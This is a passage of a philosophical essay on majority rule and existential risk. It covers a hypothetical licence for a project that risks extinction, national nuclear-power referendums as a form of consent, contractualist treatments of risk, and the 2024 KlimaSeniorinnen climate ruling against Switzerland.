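Epistemic democrats reply that a group can be wise even if most of its members are not. Besides citing Condorcet's theorem, they argue that people with different backgrounds know different things, so a large mixed group can sometimes solve a problem that a small group of experts who think alike cannot. Voters can also take shortcuts, such as following a party or commentator they trust.

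Porter and Gibbons answer that diversity helps only if people are competent enough to begin with, and that voters often choose shortcuts because the shortcuts are entertaining or flatter their existing opinions. They add that the right policy on existential risk is usually not on the ballot. This last point is good, but it is partly a complaint about the parties that draw up the choices, since the same voters might do better if they were offered the right one.

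Defenders of democracy can also point out that existing democracies are richer and less prone to famine than existing dictatorships. Porter and Gibbons do not dispute this, but they suspect that liberal institutions deserve much of the credit. They also note that outperforming dictatorships does not show that democracy would outperform an untried liberal system with unequal votes. Such a system might be better, but democracy's record is some evidence in its favour, and the untried system has no record.

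Other defenders propose reforming democracy. A constitution could protect future generations and appoint an ombudsman to enforce the protection, or younger people could have reserved seats or extra votes. Citizens chosen by lot could sit in a separate chamber, with expert advice and no need to win elections. Porter and Gibbons object that caring more about the future could leave us with "ignorant and irrational long-termism". Extra votes for the young would also violate the equality that the reform is meant to preserve. Porter and Gibbons are most hopeful about chambers chosen by lot, though they think a chamber that screened out badly informed people might do better still. These objections show that reform might not be optimal, not that it would fail, and optimality is a strange standard for deciding whether to keep equal votes.

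In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that decisions about existential risk should be more democratic. They criticise existential risk research for relying on the values of a small, unrepresentative group, many of whom regard a halt to technological progress as a catastrophe in itself. They argue that the future of the species belongs to everyone, and that anyone who excludes other people's views needs a compelling reason. They also expect diverse groups to judge more accurately, and they think ordinary people would refuse extreme gambles. Voters have an obvious reason to be careful, since they could be among the dead.

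Cremer and Kemp's evidence suggests that the public is often more cautious than its government. Surveys find little support for using nuclear weapons, and citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures. They also mention the complaint that people are too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A cautious public can still misjudge risks. If it feared every new technology, it would be right to refuse the Licence Act, but it would also refuse a vaccine it should accept. Excessive caution would still be the less dangerous kind of mistake, unless the vaccine were needed to stop something worse.

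Halstead treats climate policy as evidence against democracy, while Cremer and Kemp cite citizens' views on climate in its favour. Both could be right if elected governments do less than well-informed citizens would want. Halstead allows that special interests may distort climate policy. If they do, the remedy might be to reduce their power and leave everyone's vote as it is. The Licence Act is a harder case for Cremer and Kemp, because we have assumed that an honest parliament debated the danger and accepted it.

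### The company that ignores a ban

Now suppose that the vote goes the other way, and parliament bans the project by 60 to 40. The head of the company is convinced that a careless foreign rival will build its own version, with a 5% chance of killing everyone, unless she finishes first and makes the rival's project pointless. Since her version carries a 1% risk, she calculates that defying the ban would prevent 320 million expected deaths, so she continues the project in secret.

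If the stakes entitle the protester to obstruct the licence, they seem to entitle the company head to break the ban. A supporter of Halstead's thesis can reply that the thesis depends on which procedures would actually avoid a high-stakes error, so it supports only the one who is right. But both sincerely believe they are right, and since nobody can verify in advance who has the permission, in practice whoever is most confident will act on it.

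A right to defy the law when the stakes are very high becomes more dangerous as more people claim it. If 50 executives and officials could each defy a sound ban, and each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly judging it disastrous, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them would make that mistake. In a vote among the 50, a few such mistakes would make no difference, but if each can act alone, one person's mistake can decide the outcome.

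Governments have long cited danger to escape control. Cremer and Kemp describe how the threat of sudden nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons. Congress adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance and detention, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died when governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. An unmeasured factor may have made those disasters worse, so the study does not prove that the powers caused the deaths. It does give us reason to doubt officials who say that they could save more lives without checks on their power.

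The company head is badly placed to judge the stakes because her money and reputation depend on the answer, and experts may be too if their careers depend on the industry. Parliament cannot be the only judge either, because a limit on its power that applies only when it agrees would not constrain it. This leaves a third body, such as an inspectorate or a court, that receives its powers before the dispute begins and has to give its reasons in public. Halstead points out that many democratic theorists already accept judicial review, which he regards as undemocratic even where a democracy has chosen it. A democracy could similarly decide in advance that certain dangers need a second approval. The company head has no such mandate and has to hide what she is doing.

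We might also avoid the problem by letting high stakes justify blocking a danger but never imposing one. This would permit the protester's blockade but not the company head's conduct. The protester asks other people to go without a benefit, whereas the company head risks their lives on her calculation, and she cannot waive their claim against being put at risk. Halstead's definition of a high stakes error also supports the distinction, because failing to receive a benefit is often bad luck and not an injustice. But that support is limited, since he counts inadequate foreign aid as a severe injustice. A ban that left millions to die of a curable disease might be one too.

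The restriction also gives the wrong answer when people already face another danger. In the asteroid case, a saboteur who stopped the deflection would block a 1% risk but leave everyone facing a 5% one. The company head sees her own case this way, with the foreign rival as the asteroid. The distinction between blocking and imposing a risk is therefore a good rule of thumb when doing nothing is reasonably safe, but it cannot be the basic principle. It is still worth keeping as a rule for individuals who act alone, because the claim that a greater danger leaves no choice is easy to make and hard for others to check.

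The means used to block a risk can also do great harm. Cremer and Kemp discuss a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for preventing private individuals from building devastating weapons. Everyone might have to wear a device with cameras and microphones, and officials could send the police before anything had happened. Each part blocks a risk, but together they could give a tyrant the powers he needs. A defensible exception to majority rule therefore has to limit the means as well as the purpose.

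A power to delay would be more modest. Suppose an independent inspectorate could suspend the licence for one year while outsiders examined the risk assessment. If the project would save 2 million lives a year, 2 million people would die because of the suspension. The suspension would still be worthwhile if the examination had more than a 2.5% chance of getting the 1% extinction risk removed, since that risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and 2.5% of 80 million is 2 million. Inspectors who could renew the suspension indefinitely would have a veto over parliament, but if parliament could end it after hearing the evidence, the same 60% could vote for the project again.

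## Referendums on nuclear power: whether a majority vote counts as consent

Parliament could put the Licence Act to a referendum. Governments have held several referendums on nuclear power, and people often describe the result as the country consenting to reactors or refusing them. If a referendum really were consent, it would do more than a statute can, because someone who consents to a danger waives her own claim against it, whether or not the majority had authority over her.

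### Seven national votes

| Vote | Question | Turnout | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 5 November 1978 | Approve a law allowing nuclear power and the start-up of the Zwentendorf plant? | 64% | 50.5% no | The finished plant never ran, and parliament banned nuclear power that December |
| Sweden, 23 March 1980 (advisory) | Which of three phase-out plans? | about three quarters | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% | A plan to end nuclear power by 2010, which the government dropped in 2009 |
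| Italy, 8 November 1987 | Repeal three provisions that supported nuclear building? | 65% | about 72% to 81% yes | Italy had shut its last reactors by 1990 |
| Italy, 12–13 June 2011 | Repeal the provisions for new plants? | about 55% | 94% yes | The government's plan to return to nuclear power ended |
| Switzerland, 27 November 2016 | Close every reactor after at most 45 years? | 45% | 54.2% no | The reactors kept their open-ended licences |
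| Switzerland, 21 May 2017 | Accept an energy law that bans new plants? | just over 42% | 58.2% yes | No new plants, but existing ones may run while they are safe |
| Taiwan, 23 August 2025 | Let the Maanshan plant continue if the regulator finds no safety concerns? | 29.5% | 74.2% yes | Failed, because the yes votes fell short of a quarter of the electorate |

Austria's vote was the closest of those with a yes-or-no question. Parliament had unanimously ordered a reactor in the 1960s, and a group of power companies built it on the Danube, about 30 km upstream of Vienna, for 5.2 billion schillings (roughly 1.4 billion euros after inflation). Voters kept it from starting by a margin of 30,068 out of nearly 3.2 million votes.

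The Swedish result is harder to interpret. The first two options both let the country complete and run up to 12 reactors, then retire them as the electricity supply allowed, but the second also called for public ownership. The third would have closed the six working reactors within ten years. Nobody could vote to keep nuclear power indefinitely. Some voters left their ballots blank, and no option won a majority. In the long run, Sweden's policy came closest to the first option, which had the least support. The country still has six reactors, which produce about 30% of its electricity.

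In Taiwan, 4.34 million people voted yes and 1.51 million voted no, but the proposal needed about 5 million yes votes, a quarter of the electorate, to pass. Only about a quarter of the Swiss electorate voted for the law of 2017, so it might also have failed under the Taiwanese rule. Whether a referendum counts as public acceptance of a danger can therefore depend on how a country treats people who don't vote.

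### Checking the votes against ordinary consent

When a patient agrees to an operation, her consent normally has to meet four conditions:

- She understands what she is agreeing to, including the danger.
- She agrees voluntarily, without coercion or manipulation.
- She is the person who will bear the danger.
- She can change her mind while there is still time to stop.

These conditions give one person a great deal of power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts them with democracy, where the case for trusting ordinary people can rest on the combined judgement of many voters. A patient decides alone, with no other votes to offset her mistakes, but she may still refuse treatment that many expert physicians recommend.

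Voters were better informed in some referendums than in others. Dranseika, Piasecki and Waligora (2016), in *Relevant Information and Informed Consent in Research*, argue that medical researchers should find out what information prospective participants are likely to consider relevant. The Austrian government instead began with a programme in 1976 that told citizens what it wanted them to know about the benefits and safety of nuclear power. This set off a public argument and, in 1977, large demonstrations, which probably left voters better informed than the programme alone would have. But the vote took place in 1978, eight years before the Chernobyl accident, so no campaign could have told voters what engineers later learned from it.

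In 1987, Italians voted on three questions about nuclear power: whether a committee of ministers could choose a site when a region failed to, whether municipalities that hosted plants should receive payments, and whether the national electricity company could join nuclear projects abroad. Whether Italy should use nuclear power at all was not on the ballot, but politicians treated the answers as a verdict on it. Most Italians probably understood this, a year and a half after Chernobyl. But if consent to a policy must be as specific as consent to surgery, their votes on these three questions did not count as consent to a decision on nuclear power itself.

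All these voters cast secret ballots, so their votes were voluntary in one sense. Abstention is harder to interpret. Where a proposal needs a minimum turnout, as in Italy, or a minimum number of yes votes, as in Taiwan, opponents may deliberately stay at home. Others are ill or do not care. Nobody could reasonably treat the 70% of Taiwanese electors who did not vote as having agreed to anything.

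The case for consent is stronger for people who vote in a referendum than for those who abstain, but even voters may not have agreed to abide by the result. A voter will face the danger from nuclear power whether she votes or not, so voting no may simply be her best way to resist it, just as hostages can vote on where the hijackers should land without agreeing to the hijacking.

The third condition fails in every case, because some people who would bear the danger cannot vote or vote no. In Austria, the people who decided the matter were not always those most exposed. About 85% of voters in Vorarlberg, the westernmost province, rejected the Zwentendorf plant at the other end of the country, which was enough to tip the national result. Even if everyone living near the plant had wanted it, Vorarlberg would have refused on their behalf. With a slightly different count, distant voters could have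 imposed the danger on neighbours who did not want it.

An electorate can change its mind about reactors. Italians voted on them twice, 24 years apart, and the Swiss had already voted on them in 1984 and 1990. But a Swiss voter who turned against nuclear power in 2018 could not withdraw consent alone, as a patient can. She had to persuade a majority or move away. Moving is expensive and may mean leaving a job and a family, but it can take someone out of a reactor's range, whereas nobody could move out of range of the risk that the Licence Act authorises.

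These defects matter most when voters let a danger continue, as in Sweden in 1980 and Switzerland in 2016. Austria's vote against the Zwentendorf reactor deprived its supporters of a source of electricity but exposed nobody to a nuclear accident there. However, Austria built a coal and gas plant at nearby Dürnrohr instead, and burning coal causes air pollution that kills people, who had not consented to that risk either.

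### A veto for everyone, or for no one

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who writes about risk, thinks it is a mistake to apply informed consent to whole groups. In medicine, informed consent gives each individual a veto. A decision procedure that gives individuals no way to opt out does not obtain their informed consent, even if the organisers hold meetings, publish the risks and count everybody's vote.

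A national vote to build a reactor is more like six climbers outvoting four on whether to take a dangerous ridge, then tying the four to the rope and dragging them along, than like six climbers going ahead while the four wait at the hut. The four have not consented in either case, but in the first they are forced to take the risk anyway. The majority in a referendum may have good reasons for going ahead, but these are reasons to override the minority's refusal and do not turn it into consent.

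Yet giving each person a real veto would stop almost every project. Suppose that 1,000 people live near a planned dam and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing. All of them would agree to only about one in 23,000 such dams. Some might refuse just to be paid for changing their minds, so one person's demand for money could block a dam that would prevent floods. Hansson thinks it unrealistic to give this power to everyone affected, and adds that planners often cannot say exactly who those people are.

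Hansson's most important complaint about consent is that it directs attention to whether the public will accept a finished proposal. He would rather involve people in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives. The Zwentendorf nuclear plant illustrates the problem, since Austrians voted after it was complete and could only start it or write off the money. Involving them earlier might have made the disagreement less expensive, but it would not have produced unanimity. Earlier involvement therefore improves the decision, but those who still object have not consented.

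In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong considers a technology that nobody on Earth could avoid. Geoengineering is deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, for instance by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Under the Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines, researchers should ideally obtain the prior informed consent of the people affected. Wong points out that this could include everyone alive and people not yet born, and that even experts are deeply uncertain about what people would be consenting to.

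Wong therefore examines two substitutes. One is implied consent, which we infer from how people behave in similar situations. If they accept a certain level of danger from one technology, perhaps they accept the same level from another. Wong doubts that we can compare dangers so neatly, especially when nobody knows the probabilities, and worries that experts would be consenting on everyone's behalf. The Licence Act shows that such comparisons can mislead. A mountaineer who accepts a 1% risk of death on an expedition has not shown that she would accept the same risk for her children, or for everyone at once.

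The other substitute is hypothetical consent, which is related to Estlund's normative consent and relies on what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Wong recognises that the conditions themselves may provide all the justification. If they are fair, we could appeal to their fairness directly and leave out the imaginary agreement.

Wong argues that the choice among the three depends on one's ideal of democracy, and he does not recommend any of them. Those who want citizens to take part directly will favour explicit consent, while supporters of representative government may think it enough that people would accept the institutions that decide. So spraying sulphates is not necessarily undemocratic just because nobody can opt out.

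That seems right as a point about democracy, but Wong deliberately sets aside a separate reason for wanting consent, which is to justify imposing a danger on a particular person. A different theory of democracy does not change whether that person agreed. Implied and hypothetical consent are also weakest after a referendum, because they are ways of guessing how someone would answer if nobody could ask, and people who voted "no" have already refused.

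### Justifying a risk to each person

If unanimous consent is impossible and majority consent is not really consent, we might ask whether a risk can be justified to each person it affects. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon takes this approach in his moral theory, contractualism. As Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Scanlon holds that right actions are those we can justify to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. On the usual reading, we compare the strongest complaint any one person has against a policy with the strongest complaint anyone has against the alternative. A complaint counts even if nobody voices it, so the complaint of a child too young to vote matters as much as a voter's.

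Scanlon designed the theory to avoid adding up small complaints. In his best-known example, a worker is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon concludes that the viewers' disappointment cannot outweigh the worker's pain, however many millions are watching.

Risk makes contractualism harder to apply, because a person's complaint can concern what she might suffer or what she does suffer. *Ex ante* contractualists judge a policy by each person's chances beforehand. They can easily justify a vaccine that greatly improves everyone's chances of survival, even if it will almost certainly kill a few recipients. Johann Frick defends this view and treats mass vaccination as a separate gamble for each recipient. *Ex post* contractualists judge by outcomes and give full weight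 to the complaints of the people who will die, whoever they turn out to be.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) compares the two views using imaginary cases. A comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States, and the government can stop it in one of two ways. One man, Bob Johnson, would lose a leg under the first, and each of 40 million Californians would face a 1 in 40 million chance of death under the second. The second option has two versions. In "Guns", a separate random device threatens each Californian, and there is a 63% chance that at least one will die. In "Gas", the government releases a gas that has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing them all and is otherwise harmless. The expected number of deaths is one in both versions.

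If we judge by prospects, each Californian's complaint is trivial in both cases, so Bob should keep his leg. If we judge by outcomes, whoever fares worst in "Guns" can complain of a 63% chance of death, while even the worst-off Californian in "Gas" can complain of only a 1 in 40 million chance. Steuwer argues that a contractualist who judges by outcomes must therefore permit the gas, even though this contractualist also wanted to treat equal expected losses of life equally.

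This becomes much more serious at the scale of the Licence Act. Suppose that one project exposes each of 8 billion people to a separate 1% risk of death. It will almost certainly kill about 80 million people, very probably to within 30,000. Another project carries a single 1% risk that everyone shares, so it will kill either nobody or all 8 billion.

| What we compare | Separate 1% risks | One shared 1% risk |
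|---|---|---|
| Each person's prospects | 1% chance of death | 1% chance of death |
| Complaint of whoever fares worst | Death, almost for certain | 1% chance of death |
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 80 million |
| Chance that nobody survives | Practically zero | 1% |

Neither project is worse if we judge them by prospects. If we judge them by outcomes, the project that might end humanity is easier to justify than the one that cannot, which is hard to believe. The problem, as in the earlier comparison with a village of 1,000, is that extinction does not make any individual's complaint stronger.

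Refusing to add up complaints is meant to protect individuals from the crowd, but it has another strange result. Suppose the project in the Licence Act would certainly cure one man who will otherwise die this year. A ban would mean certain death for him, while the project would expose each opponent to only a 1% chance of death. If the strongest single complaint decides, the government should accept 80 million expected deaths to save him.

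Contractualists can avoid this by allowing complaints to add up when each is serious enough compared with the complaint on the other side. Missing part of a football match is too minor to count against torture, but a 1% chance of death may be serious enough to count against certain death. If it is, 8 billion such complaints outweigh one certain death. This seems right, but it is close to counting expected deaths. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, suspects that many contractualist principles are "aggregation by a different name". Fried argues that the others would rule out all action if we applied them to ordinary conduct, since nearly everything we do puts somebody at some risk. They would then have the same defect as a universal veto.

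James finds a similar dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If contractualists judge policies by their outcomes, most public policy is hard to justify, because a large enough programme of road building will kill someone. But if they consider only prospects, it is unclear how their advice differs from a cost-benefit calculation. Rüger prefers to judge by outcomes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, because judging by prospects has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept. For example, a lottery that conscripted a few people for lethal medical experiments might improve everyone's chances of a long life, but most people would think it monstrous.

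Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they live under. This fits nuclear power well, because someone who lives beside a reactor for 30 years without an accident has still been exposed to danger, and a theory based only on injuries would leave that out. But counting risk does not distinguish between the two projects in the table, because everyone lives under the same 1% risk in both.

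The two views also differ about compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging by prospects cannot explain why victims of useful but risky activities should receive compensation. If the gamble was fair to everyone beforehand, those it harms seem to have no complaint. The payments that Italians voted to abolish went to municipalities for hosting a plant, whether or not anyone was harmed. Such payments can make the gamble fairer, but a family that later falls ill from a leak would reasonably expect more.

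Steuwer and Frick disagree about victims whom nobody can identify. Suppose that one Californian has a rare gene that makes a dust cloud certain to kill her, but no one knows who she is. Frick would treat this as a tiny risk to each Californian if finding her were impossible or too burdensome. Steuwer replies that her death is already certain, and that officials' inability to identify her should not weaken her complaint. Steuwer's reply gives regulators a good reason to ask whether a small average risk conceals a large one for a few people, such as those unusually sensitive to radiation.

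Steuwer's point has less clear implications for the Licence Act. The 1% may reflect the experts' ignorance about whether the project has a fatal flaw. If it has one, everyone is already doomed, and if it doesn't, nobody is. The parliament has to act without knowing which, so it can hardly avoid using the 1%. But further research can reduce this kind of risk, which gives people a complaint against running it before anyone has looked properly for the flaw.

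### What a referendum adds to a statute

Contractualism still needs a vote, since somebody has to decide whether the justification is good enough. A referendum has an advantage over a statute because voters decide one question directly. In a general election, someone may support a party for its tax policy but dislike its energy policy, so we can infer little from her vote about what she thinks of reactors. The Austrian parliament had unanimously supported building one, but half the voters disagreed, so its decision could not be taken as the country's agreement.

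For the same reason, a government that wants to license an unusual danger has good reason to ask the voters first. A clear yes would show that the majority had accepted this danger, and it would give the losing side more reason to respect the result, provided they had a fair chance to persuade the majority. A narrow result on a confusing ballot would be much weaker evidence that voters had accepted the danger, and would give the losing side less reason to respect it.

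But a majority vote does not mean that everyone has consented. Suppose the country holds a referendum on the Licence Act, 60% of its 300 million voters take part, and the vote again splits 60 to 40. Then 108 million people have voted yes, 72 million have voted no and 120 million have not voted. The yes voters may have waived their own claims, if they understood the danger, but they make up less than 1.4% of the 8 billion people exposed. The referendum would also give the government a count of 72 million refusals, so it could no longer say, as it could with an ordinary statute, that it did not know who objected.

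## The Swiss climate vote and the Strasbourg judgment: whether courts may correct a majority

A majority can also leave people in danger by voting against a law that would protect them. On 13 June 2021, Swiss voters rejected a revision of the CO2 Act, the country's main climate law, by 51.6% to 48.4% on a turnout of just under 60%. The revision was meant to halve greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2030, partly through higher levies on fuel and a new charge on airline tickets. Parliament had passed it in September 2020, but opponents gathered enough signatures to force a referendum. Less than three years after the vote, the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland was violating human rights by doing too little about climate change.

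### What the Court decided

KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, an association of more than 2,000 Swiss women with an average age of 73, won the case. It argued that weak climate policy put its members at greater risk of dying in heatwaves. Greenpeace initiated the litigation. The association first petitioned the Swiss authorities in 2016 and lost in two Swiss courts. In November 2020 it applied to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. The case began before the referendum, and the women never asked anyone to overturn the result.

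On 9 April 2024, in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had breached Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life. According to the Registry's summary, this article gives people a right to effective protection by the state from the serious adverse effects of climate change on their lives, health and well-being. Switzerland had set no quantified limit on national emissions, "through a carbon budget or otherwise", and had not acted in good time. The judges also held unanimously that the Swiss courts had breached Article 6, which guarantees access to a court, because they had never seriously examined the applicant association's complaint.

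In paragraph 412, the judges acknowledged that courts cannot replace the action that legislatures and governments must take. But they added that "democracy cannot be reduced to the will of the majority" in disregard of the rule of law, and that courts therefore complement the democratic process by checking that the state meets its legal duties. Few people would dispute this general principle, but it doesn't settle which majority decisions judges may correct.

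The Court answered that question through the margin of appreciation, the latitude it allows governments in meeting their duties under the Convention. It gave Switzerland a narrow margin on whether to combat climate change and what aims to set, and a wide one on how to achieve those aims. Voters could therefore reject a fuel levy, but the state then had to find another way to protect people.

The Court did not annul the referendum and has no power to annul national decisions. It did not order Switzerland to bring back the rejected law, nor did it specify how far emissions had to fall. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* describes the remedy as declaratory, apart from €80,000 for the association's costs. The judges considered Article 8 sufficient, so they did not rule on the right to life. They declared the complaints of four individual women inadmissible. They also rejected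 two other climate cases that day on procedural grounds, as TRT World's *Europe's top court condemns Switzerland in landmark climate ruling* reports. Six young Portuguese people had brought one and a former French mayor the other.

The vote still mattered because it helped leave Switzerland without a law for cutting emissions after 2024, but it gave the state no defence. Under the law of treaties, a country cannot excuse a breach by pointing to its domestic law, and a referendum is part of how it makes that law.

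### Refusing protection and licensing a danger

Human rights lawyers distinguish a state's negative duty not to harm people from its positive duty to protect them against harm from other sources. The Swiss case concerned the positive duty. The Licence Act seems different, because in it parliament permits an operator to endanger people.

In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum beside it. In the resulting case, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the Strasbourg Court held that the Convention's positive duty to protect life requires states to regulate how dangerous activities are licensed, run and supervised. A government can therefore breach this duty by licensing a danger carelessly or by leaving it unregulated.

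To see whether the difference matters morally, we can compare two countries. The first passes the Licence Act. The second has no law about the project, and its parliament votes 60 to 40 against a bill to ban it. The project goes ahead in both countries, with the same 1% chance of killing everyone. Police in the second country may remove the protester from the gate because she is trespassing.

The licence is worse in one respect, because it can take away legal protection that people already have. In the second country that protection remains, and parliament can pass a better bill next month. A vote against a protective law is also harder to interpret. Some Swiss climate activists opposed the revised CO2 Act because they thought it too weak, so a "no" did not always mean the voter accepted the danger.

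We ordinarily think people must make great sacrifices if necessary to avoid killing strangers, but need not make the same sacrifices to rescue them. A rural commuter who votes against a fuel levy could say she is only declining to pay for someone else's safety. This is a weak defence if her own car contributes to the danger. A majority that rejects limits on its own emissions fails to protect people and also keeps its permission to harm them.

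The Court did not excuse Switzerland for producing only about 0.1% of the world's emissions. It held that each state has its own share of responsibility, and that an applicant need only show that reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that the harm would have been avoided if the state had acted. A small share of an enormous harm can still be large. If climate change killed 50 million people over a century, and each country's share of the deaths matched its share of emissions, Switzerland's share would be 50,000 people.

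The distinction between licensing and failing to prevent is therefore a reason to demand stronger justification for a licence, especially when protection would be expensive. But the distinction matters much less when a parliament understands the danger, could ban it cheaply and decides not to. The parliament in the second country would be nearly as culpable as the one that passed the Licence Act.

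### Waldron's case against judicial review

Even if a majority has failed in its duty, it doesn't follow that judges should say so. Jeremy Waldron's *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) is the best-known argument that they should not have the last word. He does not deny that people have rights against majorities. His point is that people disagree about what those rights require, and that a society needs a fair way to settle the disagreement. His argument applies to a society that meets four assumptions:

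- Its democratic institutions are in reasonably good working order, with a legislature elected by universal adult suffrage.
- Its courts are also in reasonably good order, and they are not representative bodies.
- Most of its members and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
- Its members disagree persistently, substantially and in good faith about what those rights are.

Waldron doubts that courts reach better answers about rights than legislatures do, because judges spend much of their effort on precedents and the wording of old texts, whereas legislators can discuss the moral question directly. On fairness, he points out that judges who disagree also decide by majority vote, so a court still uses majority rule but gives votes to far fewer people. A citizen who loses in parliament can at least be told that her view counted equally with everyone else's. In the Swiss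 case, about 3.2 million people voted in the referendum, compared with 17 judges in Strasbourg.

His main target is strong judicial review, in which courts can strike down a statute or refuse to apply it. The Strasbourg judgment is weaker, since it left every Swiss law in force, but it is more than advice. The Swiss parliament cannot lawfully reject the finding while Switzerland remains a party to the Convention.

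Irreversible harm raises some doubt about the first assumption. A working democracy lets the losing side try again, and the Swiss soon did. In June 2023, 59% of voters approved a law committing the country to net-zero emissions by 2050. But they could not undo the release of carbon dioxide in the meantime, much of which will warm the planet for centuries. Still, Waldron asks only that institutions work reasonably well, as Switzerland's surely did in 2021, and a well-run vote can have permanent results.

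The assumption about courts is less likely to hold when a danger is both urgent and permanent. More than seven years passed between the association's first petition and the judgment. That delay is tolerable for a harm that builds up over decades, but a judgment that took as long would be useless against a project that could kill everyone in its first year.

Irreversibility does not affect the commitment to rights, which Swiss voters had recently shown. In November 2018, two thirds of them rejected an initiative to put the Swiss constitution above most international law. Its supporters had promoted it as a vote against foreign judges. The result helps the Court's defenders because it suggests that most voters were willing to stay under a treaty whose judges might rule against them.

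The assumption about disagreement fits least well. People who debate abortion or free speech disagree about what rights there are, but the dispute over the Licence Act is mostly about how likely the catastrophe is. A government can also fail to protect people without disagreeing about their rights. The Court noted, for example, that Switzerland had missed emissions targets it had set for itself. But this does not give judges much more power to decide how large a risk is, because they have no special skill at estimating probabilities, as the German court accepted in the Kalkar case.

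Irreversible harm therefore leaves Waldron's assumptions mostly intact but weakens his comparison of results. A mistaken licence can do permanent harm and a mistaken delay usually does less, so a second check has value even if the judges are no wiser than parliament. Waldron could answer that it is especially important that nobody be excluded from a permanent decision. That is a good reason not to let judges license a danger on their own, but a weaker objection to letting them require parliament to justify licensing one.

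Waldron also distinguishes the people who make a decision from the people whose rights it affects. The usual worry about majority tyranny is that a majority of voters will sacrifice the rights of a separate minority. Older women are such a minority to some extent, because heat is much more dangerous to them than to most voters. Under the Licence Act, the majority endangers itself as well, so a court could not justify intervening on the ground of majority tyranny alone, at least on behalf of the country's own citizens.

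### The argument over the judgment

The British judge, Tim Eicke, was the only dissenter on Article 8. He agreed that the Swiss courts had treated the association unfairly, and he shared the majority's sense of urgency about the climate. But he objected that the Court had created a new right that the Convention's text and earlier cases did not support. He also feared that the judgment would be counterproductive, because governments might spend time on litigation instead of cutting emissions. An essay in Persuasion, an online magazine, takes up his warning and cites the 2023 vote as evidence that voters can deal with the problem themselves when politicians treat them like adults.

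A critic in the UK Human Rights Blog (2025) argues that the Court failed to respect Switzerland's margin of appreciation. The complaint has some merit, because the judges said that Switzerland could choose its own means but faulted it for not quantifying its emissions limits, and a carbon budget is arguably one of those means. The defence is that nobody can tell whether a government is pursuing a climate aim if it never says how much it will emit.

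The reaction was especially sharp in Switzerland, as Blattner (2025) notes in *Separation of Powers and KlimaSeniorinnen*. Commentators in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, a leading Zurich newspaper, accused the judges of making policy that belonged to Swiss voters. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Implementing KlimaSeniorinnen* describes responses that ranged from celebration to calls to leave the Convention system. In June 2024, both chambers of parliament adopted declarations against the judgment. The National Council, the larger chamber, passed its declaration by 111 votes to 72, accusing the Court of "judicial activism" and calling on the government to tell the Council of Europe, to which the Court belongs, that Switzerland had already done enough.

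Christina Eckes, a professor of European law in Amsterdam, defended the ruling on democratic grounds in *It's the Democracy, Stupid!* (2024). She regards the protection of fundamental rights as one of the conditions of democracy, so judges can enforce those rights without opposing democracy. In *KlimaSeniorinnen and the Choice Between Imperfect Options* (2024), published by Columbia Law School, the Zurich law professor Johannes Reich discusses the case in the context of widespread disillusionment with what democracy can achieve on climate change. He points out that the women used a legal route their democracy had left open to them instead of giving in to fatalism.

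This defence works best if Switzerland really agreed to let the Court decide such questions. It joined the Convention in 1974, and in 2018 its voters declined to weaken international law. Eicke's dissent is still a serious challenge, because people who accept a court's authority over one set of rights have not obviously accepted it over every right the court later discovers. But a treaty that protected people only against the dangers its drafters knew about in 1950 would not protect them against most new technologies. Eicke and the defenders therefore disagree mainly about how far the consent of 1974 extends, and neither side can settle that by appealing to democracy in general.

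### Whether Switzerland complied

The Committee of Ministers, delegates from the Council of Europe's 46 member governments, supervises how states carry out the Court's judgments. In August 2024, the Swiss government said that its climate policy already met the judgment's requirements. It also opposed letting more associations bring climate cases, but it paid the costs on time and sent the Committee a report. The association, several groups of NGOs and Switzerland's own human rights institution asked the Committee to reject that report, according to EJIL: Talk!, a blog on international law.

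Swissinfo's *European court climate ruling* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the Committee accepted that Switzerland had closed the gaps in its federal legislation. It still wanted evidence that the country had properly quantified its emissions limits. In its September decision, the Council of Europe's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025), the Committee noted that Switzerland had done this "by a method of its choice". It invited the government to consider an independent national body to monitor its climate policy, and it kept the case open.

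The Committee also "strongly welcomed" the legislation Switzerland had adopted "following the Court's judgment". This gives the judgment too much credit because, as International IDEA points out, the laws the government relied on predated it. Parliament had passed the new CO2 Act on 15 March 2024, 25 days before the ruling, and voters had approved the net-zero law the year before. A detailed regulation under the CO2 Act followed in April 2025, but elected politicians and voters had already made the main decisions.

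On 30 September 2026, the government told the Committee that it would not set up a climate council. In *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, Boillet and Blattner (2026) see the refusal as part of a pattern of resistance that began with the judgment. Greenpeace Schweiz's *Klima-Urteil* (2026) called for a tougher line. The refusal was not clearly a breach, because the Committee had only invited Switzerland to consider a council.

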